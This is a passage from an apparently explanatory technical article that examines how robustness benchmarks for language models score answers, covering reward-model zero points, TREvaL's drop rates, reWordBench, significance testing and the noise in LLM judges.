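ParaEval can lower scores as well as raise them. In English, it changed 102 of the smallest model's ARC-Easy answers from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. In one of those 149 cases, the correct option was "the direction of the motion", but the model switched to "distance traveled", a shorter phrasing of a wrong option. Janeiro and colleagues argue that such answers were originally right only because the wrong options were awkwardly worded.

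They also tried paraphrasing only the correct option, which raised the smallest English model's score on MMLU from 33.3% to 62.5%. They interpret such gains as evidence of knowledge that the original wording had hidden. However, much of this gain could come from giving one option more chances to get the highest score. If all the scores were random, a correct option with six phrasings would beat three wrong options with one phrasing each 6/9 of the time, or 67%. Paraphrasing every option, as ParaEval does, largely avoids this problem.

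The standard method also scores each option without showing the model the others, and using several phrasings doesn't correct this weakness. Borchmann (2025) argues that this is the main reason ARC-Challenge looks harder than ARC-Easy for modern models. The scores above fit that explanation. Qwen2.5-72B scored only 66.2% on ARC-Challenge in English even with ParaEval, while the much smaller Gemma-2-9B scored 90% when Hua and colleagues showed it all four options and graded its written reply. Gemma-2 had also been trained to follow instructions, which may explain some of the difference.

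Scoring each option by its highest-scoring phrasing also determines what ParaEval measures. When Janeiro and colleagues instead averaged each option's scores across its phrasings, the smallest English model's lead on ARC-Easy grew to 4.84 points, about twice its lead under standard scoring. They chose the maximum because they wanted to know whether a model recognises a fact in at least one wording. A robustness benchmark has to measure whether the model still recognises the fact when the wording changes, and taking the maximum hides that variation.

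## Scoring open answers with a reward model

TREvaL, the 2023 benchmark that is the source of the computer-crime example, grades open answers with a reward model. Reward models learn only to compare answers, which limits what anyone can calculate from TREvaL's scores, even though they look like marks out of 100.

### Training on pairs of answers

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of the next word. To train one, researchers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then turns two scores into a probability. For a prompt *x* and answers *y*₁ and *y*₂,

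*P*(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*R*(*x*, *y*₁) − *R*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

*R* is the score that the reward model gives. Training reduces the loss

−log σ(*R*(*x*, preferred answer) − *R*(*x*, rejected answer)),

averaged over all the pairs. If the preferred answer scores 5 and the rejected one 3, the predicted probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the preferred answer scores one point less than the rejected one, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the two scores the other way.

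The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding a constant to every score changes no predicted preference. Scores of 105 and 103, for example, give the same loss as 5 and 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. The loss therefore doesn't determine what a score of zero means, or whether a 40 on one prompt is as good as a 40 on another.

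TREvaL takes its scorers from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write several answers to each of a set of questions that others had written to draw out harmful replies. A team of more than 70 people ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so detailed instructions for making methamphetamine count as helpful. The researchers used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model, which picked the answer that people preferred in 78.13% of new pairs. They used the harmlessness rankings to train a "cost model", which gives higher scores to more harmful answers.

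The cost model in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) has a fixed zero because its loss includes an extra term that pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The reward model's loss has no such term.

### TREvaL's results

Wang and colleagues alter each of their 1,000 questions by misspelling words, swapping nearby words, or replacing words with synonyms. They apply each change at three strengths, affecting 10%, 20% or 33% of the sentence. The model under test answers the clean question and its nine variants, and the reward and cost models rate every answer.

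At the lightest strength, a short question may not change at all. In the printed examples, light swapping and light synonym replacement both leave the eight-word question about the name Veronica unchanged. This probably helps explain why neither lowered any model's average rating by more than 2.1%.

Three of the seven models form a sequence. Llama-7B was trained only to predict text, Alpaca-7B is Llama-7B after fine-tuning on example instructions, and Beaver-7B is Alpaca-7B after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. The next table shows averages over all nine variants. The falls in points are calculated from the paper's average ratings.

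| Model | Clean rating | Fall in points | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 22.6 | 1.8 | 7.81% |
| Alpaca-7B | 37.2 | 2.9 | 7.80% |
| Beaver-7B | 43.2 | 4.7 | 10.98% |
| Llama2-7B | 50.2 | 2.4 | 4.89% |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 60.8 | 3.3 | 5.41% |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 62.5 | 3.9 | 6.26% |
| Llama2-chat-70B | 63.6 | 3.2 | 5.02% |

Misspellings did by far the most harm. At the highest strength, they lowered Beaver-7B's rating by 34%, compared with 11% for swapped words and 7% for synonyms. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

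Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models more helpful but less robust, but their drop rates only partly support this. The drop rate was the same for Llama-7B and the instruction-tuned Alpaca-7B, and only about half a percentage point higher for Llama2-7B's chat version than for Llama2-7B. The main support is the three-point increase from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-7B.

The paper also plots how the performance of these three models responds to small changes in their weights. It reports that the plot was least flat for Llama-7B and flattest for Beaver-7B, and treats this as confirmation. But a flatter plot normally means a model is less sensitive to changes in its weights, so the result as printed suggests the opposite. In any case, sensitivity to altered weights is different from sensitivity to typos.

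The results on harm are mixed. The average cost rose by about 7.5% for Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B and by 1% or less for the Llama2-chat models, and it fell slightly for Llama-7B. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their perturbations to provoke harmful answers.

Comparisons between the older and newer Llama families are unreliable because the two received different prompts. The older models got each question inside a conversation template, but the researchers gave Llama2 models the bare question because the template led them to write the user's lines as well as their own. In one example, Llama2-chat-7B's answers about what it means to cross the rainbow bridge scored 73 with the bare question and 52.3 with the template, although they begin almost identically. Heavy misspelling lowered the rating by 52% without the template and by 70% with it. This is only one question, but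 that gap is much larger than the differences between model families in the table.

### Moving the zero point

Since the drop rate is a share of the clean rating, it depends on where the scale has its zero. If someone subtracts a constant *c* from every score, the fall stays the same but the clean rating shrinks:

*drop rate* = (*clean* − *perturbed*) / (*clean* − *c*).

The same drop in points is a larger percentage of a low clean rating than of a high one, so ranking two models by percentage drop can reverse their order. The heaviest misspelling lowered Llama-7B's rating from 22.6 to 15.7 and Beaver-7B's from 43.2 to 28.4.

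| Scale | Llama-7B | Beaver-7B |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 6.9 / 22.6 = 30.5% | 14.8 / 43.2 = 34.3% |
| 10 subtracted from every score | 6.9 / 12.6 = 54.8% | 14.8 / 33.2 = 44.6% |

Beaver-7B is less robust than Llama-7B on the printed scale, but the order reverses after the subtraction. Both scales agree equally well with every human comparison, so the reward model's training gives no reason to prefer either scale.

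The averages behind the claim about fine-tuning also change in this way. Subtracting 10 brings Llama-7B and Beaver-7B almost level, at 14.0% and 14.3%. Subtracting 15 gives 23.2% for Llama-7B, 13.1% for Alpaca-7B and 16.8% for Beaver-7B, which makes fine-tuning seem to improve robustness.

A subtraction of this size is plausible. A natural zero would be the rating of a worthless answer. When heavy misspelling garbled the computer-crime question, Beaver-7B replied that a game of croquet uses nine hoops. The reward model rated this reply 26.7, which is higher than Llama-7B's average on clean questions. Ratings for different prompts may not be comparable, but the example gives no reason to think that the printed zero corresponds to a worthless answer.

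Wang and colleagues say that they normalise the scores, but they give no formula. The formula matters because adding the same number to every score, or subtracting it, would change the drop rates, while multiplying every score by the same number would not. They also argue that only the drop rate indicates robustness, not absolute ratings, but the drop rate has an absolute rating as its denominator.

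Raw scores from a Beaver cost model confirm that TREvaL's costs were converted in some way. The raw scores average about 3.6 on a general set of prompts in *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, whereas TREvaL's average costs lie between 25 and 40. Multiplying the raw scores could account for that difference, so the comparison doesn't show whether the conversion also moved the zero point. If it didn't, the explanation of the name Veronica, with a cost of 20.2, would count as unsafe. The cost model may simply misjudge ordinary questions like this one, since its training prompts were mostly provocative.

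The zero point of a reward model's scores can be set during training. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* proposes a penalty that makes the scores in each batch sum to zero. A score of zero then means roughly "average for the training data". This helps keep scores within bounds, but zero still isn't a sensible base for percentages.

A drop in points doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is, and by this measure the claim that fine-tuning reduces robustness has more support. Scores fell by 1.8 points for Llama-7B, 2.9 for Alpaca-7B and 4.7 for Beaver-7B. But if a model's answers are poor to begin with, its score has less room to fall. Llama2-7B's average rating was slightly higher with a third of the sentence misspelled than with a fifth (44.6 against 44.2), which suggests that its answers had already stopped depending much on the details of the question. Beaver-7B's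 answers to the most heavily misspelled questions still scored 28.4, above Llama-7B's answers to the clean ones. TREvaL therefore shows that the fine-tuned models lose more points on this scale, but not that fine-tuning makes a model worse at coping with typos.

### Why Beaver may be a special case

Two features of the design could exaggerate Beaver-7B's losses in particular. Both are inferences, since nobody seems to have tested their effect.

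The first is the choice of questions, which favours ones that Beaver-7B answered at length. Some of those answers will have been long because the question's wording happened to suit the model. Rewording the question would then tend to shorten the answer, and if the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, Beaver-7B's rating would fall even if the rewording were harmless. The effect on the other models would be smaller, because nobody selected the questions by the length of their answers. Choosing the questions by reading them, or with a model that isn't being tested, would avoid the problem.

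Second, Beaver-7B was trained with the same kind of scorer. Ji and colleagues used their reward and cost models to fine-tune Alpaca-7B, and they report the same accuracy for their reward model as Dai and colleagues report for the one used to train the first version of Beaver. Beaver-7B has therefore learned to produce answers that this scorer rates highly, at least for prompts like those in its training. Misspelled prompts may disrupt that learned style and lower the rating more than they lower the answer's usefulness. The advantage from this training can't be overwhelming, though, because the Llama2-chat models score much higher than Beaver-7B on the same scale.

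### The scorer also reads the altered prompt

TREvaL gives the reward model the clean prompt with the first answer and the perturbed prompt with the second. A change in rating can therefore come from the answer or from the scorer's reaction to the prompt. If *x* and *y* are the clean prompt and its answer, and *x*′ and *y*′ are the perturbed ones, then

*R*(*x*, *y*) − *R*(*x*′, *y*′) = [*R*(*x*, *y*) − *R*(*x*, *y*′)] + [*R*(*x*, *y*′) − *R*(*x*′, *y*′)].

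TREvaL reports the sum of the two brackets. The first is the difference in score between two answers to the same question, which is what a robustness benchmark needs to measure. The second is the difference in score when the same answer is paired with two prompts, so it measures only the reward model.

In one published example, the altered question was "what is the meaning that veronica in english?" Beaver-7B gave nearly the same answer as before, with only a few details missing, but its reward model score fell from 42.3 to 31.9. We can't tell from the published figures whether the missing details account for the whole fall or whether the odd prompt would have lowered the score of any answer.

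The second bracket should arguably be small. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) suggests that changing one word without changing a prompt's meaning probably won't change which answers are helpful, so scores for the two prompts should be comparable. It also allows that the learned scores may vary sharply between prompts. Comparable scores seem a reasonable starting assumption for a clean question and a lightly misspelled copy, but there is direct evidence that small changes to a prompt can matter.

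*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) held responses fixed and changed only a demographic detail in the prompt. The reward model gave the same response systematically higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. In the Interconnects article, changing only the chat template also shifted scores. The Beaver cost model gave the preferred answers in a set of 985 pairs an average of 3.61 with the correct template and 2.68, or 26% less, with an incorrect one. Processing the texts in batches of different sizes hardly changed the average, so computational noise doesn't explain the difference.

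*Poolwise* (2026) includes tests that could measure more generally how much the prompt contributes to the score. One scores each response under its own prompt and under several wrong ones. Another pairs the same generic reply with many prompts and checks whether its score correlates with the average score of the real replies to each prompt. If it does, part of what looks like answer quality is the prompt's effect on the score.

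### reWordBench

Since 2023, researchers have mostly tested the robustness of reward models instead of using them to test language models. No robustness benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to have adopted TREvaL's scoring. But the tests of reward models show how far a benchmark can rely on a reward model's scores.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) starts from RewardBench, a standard test in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better response higher. One prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better response is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse one names three animals.

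They then applied 28 transformations of three kinds:

- **Controlled transformations** insert the text into fixed templates, for example with ten quotation marks on each side, spaces around punctuation or a meaningless web link at the end.
- **Naturalistic transformations** imitate noise in real use through paraphrases, typing errors, deleted words, and translation into Spanish and back.
- **Domain-targeted transformations** apply to code, maths or safety items. One adds the comment "# bad" after every line of a correct program and "# good" after every line of a wrong one.

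Most of the alterations change both responses in the same way. Adding quotation marks to a response might justify a lower score, so Wu and colleagues check only whether the better response still ranks first. Each comparison stays within one prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of the reward scores doesn't affect it.

All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, and under some transformations they did worse than guessing. In the maths items, the correct solution always gave its final answer in a box and the wrong solution always gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had partly learned to recognise the format. Among the seven models that score each response separately, the one that did best on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

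Some transformations hardly affected ranking accuracy but still changed the scores drastically. This matters for TREvaL because it uses the scores directly. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly under both wordings of a prompt and still give much lower scores under one of them, and TREvaL would count that as a drop in the language model's performance.

Wu and colleagues also trained a more robust reward model. They had a language model paraphrase each training response and penalised differences between the two scores:

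*loss* = (*R*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + α(*R*(*x*, *y*) − *R*(*x*, *ỹ*))²,

where *s* is a human rating, *ỹ* is the paraphrase and α, usually 10, sets the strength of the penalty. Because this model learns from ratings instead of pairs, the raters' scale fixes its zero, although percentages would still depend on where that scale starts. The table shows accuracy before and after the transformations. Guessing scores 50%.

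| Items | Standard training | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtler differences, the accuracy drop shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that change came from a lower starting score, but accuracy on the transformed items also rose by 3.6 points. On the safety items, the robust model was less accurate both before and after the transformations. Its gains elsewhere extend to transformations very unlike paraphrases. When the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers or to choose answers for further training, an LLM judge preferred the robust model's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

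This training would only partly solve TREvaL's problem, because it used paraphrases of responses rather than prompts. Paraphrasing the prompts worked less well in early experiments. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used reWordBench to compare other training methods.

Robustness also depends on the type of reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two types in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model, like TREvaL's, computes a score from a language model's internal representation of the text. An implicit one scores a response by how much more probable it has become since training began. With the same data, starting model and loss, the implicit type was less robust to paraphrased and translated responses because it relies more on the particular words. Explicit models are not necessarily stable either. *Preference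 Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for rewrites that keep the meaning but reverse a correct preference, and tested a later version of the Beaver reward model, among others.

### Comparing both answers under the clean prompt

A simple change to TREvaL would remove both the arbitrary zero and the scorer's reaction to the altered prompt: score both answers against the clean prompt and take the difference for each question,

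*d*ᵢ = *R*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *R*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ′).

Taking the difference between the two scores cancels any constant attached to the prompt. It also uses the reward model for the task it learned, comparing two answers to one prompt. With raw scores, σ(*d*ᵢ) is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the answer to the clean prompt. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%, which means no predicted preference. An average probability is easier to interpret than a percentage of a score with no natural zero.

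The comparison also needs a noise floor, the variation in scores when the prompt stays the same. To measure it, researchers could generate two answers to each clean prompt and calculate the same score differences. Differences between clean and perturbed prompts show an effect of the perturbation only to the extent that they exceed this noise floor.

Scoring against the clean prompt assumes that the user meant the clean question. If a misspelling has turned "veronica" into "vejonica", a reasonable answer to the new question would count as a failure. A request for clarification would probably also score badly, even when it is the most sensible reply. The method therefore needs a check that the perturbation preserved the meaning. Scores can also depend heavily on an answer's style, as reWordBench shows. If typos lead a model to write in a different format, the format itself may change the score.

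### Reward Auditor's statistical test

An average difference could be due to chance, so it also needs a significance test. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents one for reward models that would suit the paired differences above.

For each pair of responses, one method compares the reward model's confidence in the better one, σ(*R*(*x*, better) − *R*(*x*, worse)), before and after a perturbation. This detects changes that accuracy misses. If confidence falls from 95% to 55%, the ranking is still correct, but a slightly stronger perturbation could reverse it.

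They then subtract the second confidence from the first for every pair. If the perturbation has no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. A program therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. With *B* rounds of flipping and *c* such results,

*p* = (*c* + 1) / (*B* + 1).

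If 4 of 999 rounds match or exceed the real result, *p* is 0.005. The test doesn't require the differences to follow a bell curve. Zang and colleagues also adjust for the number of tests, because testing many perturbations would otherwise produce some false positives.

One audit tested 26 reward models under ten perturbations, five applied to prompts and five to responses. On chat items, random character errors in the prompt significantly lowered the confidence of 11 models, and irrelevant web links did so for 13. Changes to the responses did more harm. Synonyms affected 20 models, and translation into another language affected 22. The paper's text puts the number of models vulnerable to both groups of changes at 21, but counting the markers in its results table gives 15.

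These results support the worry about TREvaL's scorer, since typos in a prompt affected many reward models even when they were comparing answers to the same prompt. They don't show how much the Beaver reward model contributed to TREvaL's drops, because it was not among the 26 tested.

Reward Auditor calculates effect size by dividing the average change in a model's confidence by the standard deviation of the changes, so the result depends on how consistent a fall is as well as how large. An average fall of 2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 4 gives an effect of 0.5, while a fall of 10 points with a standard deviation of 40 gives only 0.25. The test detects only falls. It doesn't flag a rise of 0.489 standard deviations in one model's confidence when responses gained headings and lists, although a scorer whose confidence changes because of formatting is unreliable in either direction.

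Zang and colleagues also tested whether the audit predicts problems when a reward model is used for training. They chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one language model on clean data and one on perturbed data. The higher the reward model's risk, the less often GPT-4o preferred the language model trained on perturbed data to the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Leaving out reward models with intermediate risk probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would across all 26.

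For a benchmark like TREvaL, evaluators could run the same sign-flipping test using one difference, *d*ᵢ, per question. With 1,000 questions, even a trivial loss of quality could be statistically significant, so they should report the average difference with the *p*-value, either in the reward model's units or as a predicted preference rate.

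## Scoring open answers with a language model as judge

An LLM judge needs no special training on human preferences, and evaluators can change what it grades for by editing its instructions. On an open question, the judge has no correct answer to compare with each reply, whereas in the study by Hua and colleagues it had one.

### Grades, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest method is to have the judge grade one answer at a time, often from 1 to 5. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025), a benchmark for scientific uses of language models, has GPT-4o grade open answers this way and uses programs to measure how much the answers overlap with a reference text. It also includes three perturbed versions of each set of open questions.

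A judge can instead compare two answers and choose the better one or, in some benchmarks, declare a tie. The second answer may come from a fixed reference model or from the same model given a differently worded prompt. Judges often favour the answer they see first, so careful evaluators show each pair in both orders. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) does this and converts the swapped result back to the original order. If the judge picks the answer shown first after the swap with probability *p*, the answer originally shown first has probability 1 − *p*.

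A rubric divides quality into separate criteria, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. For a medical question, a criterion might be "tells the user to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm". *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes instructions for writing criteria that each test a single thing, have a clear line between pass and fail, and avoid vague words such as "good". Writing criteria by hand is slow. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,800 hours of human work on a benchmark with about 2,500 criteria, or roughly an hour per criterion.

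### The best and worst of eleven wordings

RobustAlpacaEval, by Cao and colleagues, compares each answer with one from a reference model. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers and also acted as the judge. The benchmark doesn't simply count wins, but averages the judge's probability of preferring the tested model's answer:

*weighted win rate* = (1/*N*) Σ *P*(tested model's answer preferred to the reference answer).

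A win rate of 50% means the tested model does as well as the reference. For each request, the researchers found the worst, average and best win rates over the original wording and its ten paraphrases, then averaged each of the three over all requests. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Original wording | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.3 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 36.6 |
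| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 17.5 | 5.4 | 20.0 | 39.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 4.2 | 21.8 | 45.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.6 | 5.4 | 19.5 | 43.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.5 | 4.8 | 24.0 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 8.7 | 31.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2 | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 |

These models are now outdated, but the gaps between wordings were large. Llama-2-70B-chat did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo with the best wording of each request, but its win rate was below 10% with the worst. Using a single wording could also make comparisons between models misleading. Llama-2-7B-chat led ChatGPT by 8 points on the original requests, but the two were almost level when averaged across wordings.

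The gap between the best and worst wordings is much larger than the effect of any one style of writing, because the worst wording differs from request to request and the researchers identified it only after seeing the scores. Picking the extremes also magnifies chance variation. The highest and lowest of eleven draws from a normal distribution are about 3.2 standard deviations apart on average. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the standard deviation was 15.6 points, so the expected gap would be about 50 points, close to the actual 45.5. The gap therefore provides little information beyond the standard deviation, and neither figure separates the effect of wording from chance.

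Cao and colleagues also asked whether different models do badly on the same wordings. They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the models rank the wordings identically. It was 0.238 for the seven models together and 0.548 for the two Gemma models, which they class as weak and strong agreement. But unrelated rankings don't give a *W* of zero. With *k* models they give 1/*k* on average, which is 0.143 for seven models and 0.5 for two. The average rank correlation between pairs of models allows for this:

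*average correlation* = (*kW* − 1) / (*k* − 1).

Agreement between the models' rankings of the wordings is 0.11 for all seven models and hardly different, at 0.10, for the two Gemma models alone. Cao and colleagues conclude that each model has its own bad wordings. They may be right, but the rankings would look much the same if most of the variation were chance. Testing a model again on the same eleven wordings would help settle this, since a wording that is bad for that model should do badly both times.

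### What TrustGen's open score measures

On TrustGen, the benchmark in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, models seem much less robust on open questions than on annotated ones, which have a known answer. GPT-3.5-turbo scores 92.63% on annotated questions and 66.15% on open ones. All ten models with both scores do worse on open questions, by 26 to 39 points.

| Model | Annotated | Open |
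|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 98.40% | 71.35% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 97.76% | 58.27% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.79% | 61.92% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.63% | 66.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.71% | 51.54% |

The two columns measure different things. The annotated score is the share of questions on which the model's response stays the same after the perturbation, so a wrong answer that stays wrong counts as robust. For the open score, a judge compares the model's answers to the clean and perturbed prompts:

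*open score* = ties / (ties + wins for the clean prompt + wins for the perturbed prompt).

A better answer after the perturbation therefore lowers the score as much as a worse one.

The paper describes 400 questions of each type, but its percentages fit 312 annotated questions and 520 open ones. With 520 questions, the margin of error on GPT-3.5-turbo's open score is about 4 points, too small to explain the gap.

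Random variation between runs is a more serious possibility, which the researchers raise. They set the temperature to zero because, they explain, a model running at a higher temperature may answer the same prompt differently each time, which would distort the results. Nine of the 19 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have no open score because the researchers could not use that setting on the models' platforms.

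Deliberate randomness therefore can't explain the gaps in the table, but near-ties between tokens could. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, an added emoji can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. The new answer may be just as good, but the judge may still rate one above the other. On an annotated question, an equally small shift in probabilities usually leaves the answer unchanged.

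How much of the gap this explains depends on how often the judge declares a tie between two different but equally good answers. If it does so 70% of the time, a perfectly robust model would score about 70%, and GPT-3.5-turbo would fall short by only 4 points. If it does so 95% of the time, the shortfall would be 29 points. TrustGen doesn't report this rate, so its results don't establish that models are less robust on open questions. They do suggest that the perturbations made some answers worse, because the judge chose answers to the clean prompts more often than answers to the perturbed ones. Chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers of wins, as long as the order of the answers didn't favour either set.

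### Measuring the noise floor

Like TREvaL, TrustGen needs a noise floor, which here is the tie rate between two answers to the same clean prompt. Researchers could generate both answers at an ordinary temperature, then generate an answer to the perturbed prompt at the same temperature and have the judge compare it with a clean one:

*effect of the perturbation* = tie rate between two clean answers − tie rate between a clean and a perturbed answer.

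This method would also let the nine excluded models take part. Repeating the clean prompt at temperature zero would not work, because the model would usually return the same text and the tie rate would be close to 100%.

The difference between wins and losses is also useful. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the comparison did not end in a tie on 33.85% of the open questions. If the answer to the clean prompt won on 20% of the questions and the answer to the perturbed prompt won on 13.85%, the net loss would be 6.15 points, much milder than the open score suggests.

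Noise affects an average grade less, because random rises and falls largely cancel out. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, had models fill in missing sentences in stories and news articles, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the results from 1 to 5 on five qualities. They repeated the generation step five times for four models on a tenth of the benchmark. The standard deviation of a model's average grade was only 0.012 to 0.044 points, so a perturbation that lowered the average by 0.2 would stand out clearly. Fluctuations don't cancel out this way in TrustGen's tie rate, which falls whenever one breaks a tie, or in RobustAlpacaEval's gap, which comes from the most extreme scores.

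### Rewording the judge's instructions

The judge's own verdicts also need a noise floor. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items that people had already labelled. Each judge saw every item under two instructions that differed only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also saw each instruction twice without any change. The researchers then calculated

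*cost of rewording* = agreement between repeats of one instruction − agreement between the two instructions.

Almost all the judges ran at temperature zero. The table gives the average cost in percentage points.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Items | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 250 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 250 | 5.7 |
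| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 130 | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 250 | 3.4 |

The researchers treat losses below 2 points as unimportant. They also adjust for the 25 judges coming from only eight developers, because models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. After this adjustment, the loss is clearly above 2 points on the first two tasks but not on the last two.

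Much of the effect for summaries comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to give inconsistent ratings. Grouping the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the effect from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the original rating changes were by one point on the scale.

A judge can be unstable even if rewording lowers its agreement only slightly. The next table gives results for the summaries, with agreement in percent and the drop from rewording in percentage points.

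| Judge | Same instruction twice | Two instructions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 66.8 | 33.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.8 | 79.2 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2 | 84.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.0 | 61.6 | 5.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the cheapest of the four and has the lowest agreement between the two instructions. It gave conflicting judgments on a third of the summaries even when nothing had changed, so rewording the instruction could lower agreement only a little further.

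The mathematics shows why noise hides the effect. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the judge gives verdict *k* under one instruction and *q*ₖ the probability under the other. The expected cost is

½ Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)².

Suppose a judge answers "yes" with a probability of 90% under one instruction and 60% under the other. The formula squares this difference, so the measured effect of changing the instruction is 9 points. If extra randomness moves both probabilities halfway towards 50%, they become 70% and 55%, and the measured effect drops to 2.25 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where a judge's agreement with itself is below 90%, which excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task.

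They saw the same thing when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software that did not let them set the temperature. On the summaries, its self-agreement fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured drop due to rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4. Evaluators should therefore measure a judge's noise in the same software that will run the benchmark.

The study includes no OpenAI models, and no independent person or model checked that the two instructions in each pair require exactly the same judgement. Readers can check this themselves, because there are only 40 pairs and the paper prints all the instructions.

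The instability also matters less within one robustness benchmark than these figures suggest. A benchmark normally gives its judge the same instructions for clean and perturbed prompts, so an instruction that makes the judge stricter lowers both sets of grades. The risk is larger when comparing benchmarks whose judges have different instructions. *When Rubrics Backfire* shows a similar risk with rubrics, where edits that seemed harmless and passed the usual checks lowered a judge's accuracy on certain kinds of material by up to 27.9%.

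### Changing the answer instead

A perturbed prompt can change the layout, length or phrasing of a model's answer, so a robustness benchmark depends on how its judge responds to these changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software for testing this. A language model rewrites answers in ways that should not change the verdict, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing or lengthening the text. It also rewrites answers to reverse the correct verdict. The software then calculates how often the judge gives the expected verdict.

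The researchers tested four judges that are now fairly old: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The judges decide whether a response is harmful in FORTRESS and HarmBench, and grade a school essay from 1 to 6 in Persuade. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected ones, averaged over the judges. The layout row averages three separate tests.

| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
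|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated) | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |
| Layout | 78.3 | 55.6 | 42.5 |
| Paraphrase | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Longer version | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| Correct verdict reversed | 50.0 | 63.3 | not tested |

With the unaltered answers in the first row as the baseline, only the HarmBench results fit Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes to layout do more damage than paraphrases. On Persuade, the judges gave the expected grade to 37.5% of the unaltered essays and 42.5% of those with a changed layout, so accuracy didn't drop. Both figures are low mostly because it is hard to match a human grade exactly on a six-point scale. On FORTRESS, layout changes lowered accuracy by 5 points and paraphrases by 26.

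Most tests used about ten answers, which leaves a margin of error of around 30 points for a single judge. The figures are therefore weak evidence of which judge is best, but they show why a score should be read with an estimate of how much it varies by chance.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of error. On FORTRESS, only half of the answers that should have reversed the judges' verdict did so, and the rate for individual judges ranged from 30% to 70%. The judges made similar errors on longer material. When the researchers inserted violations into 16 records of agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 missed five and the other three judges missed two each.

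### Whether rubric scores respond to damage

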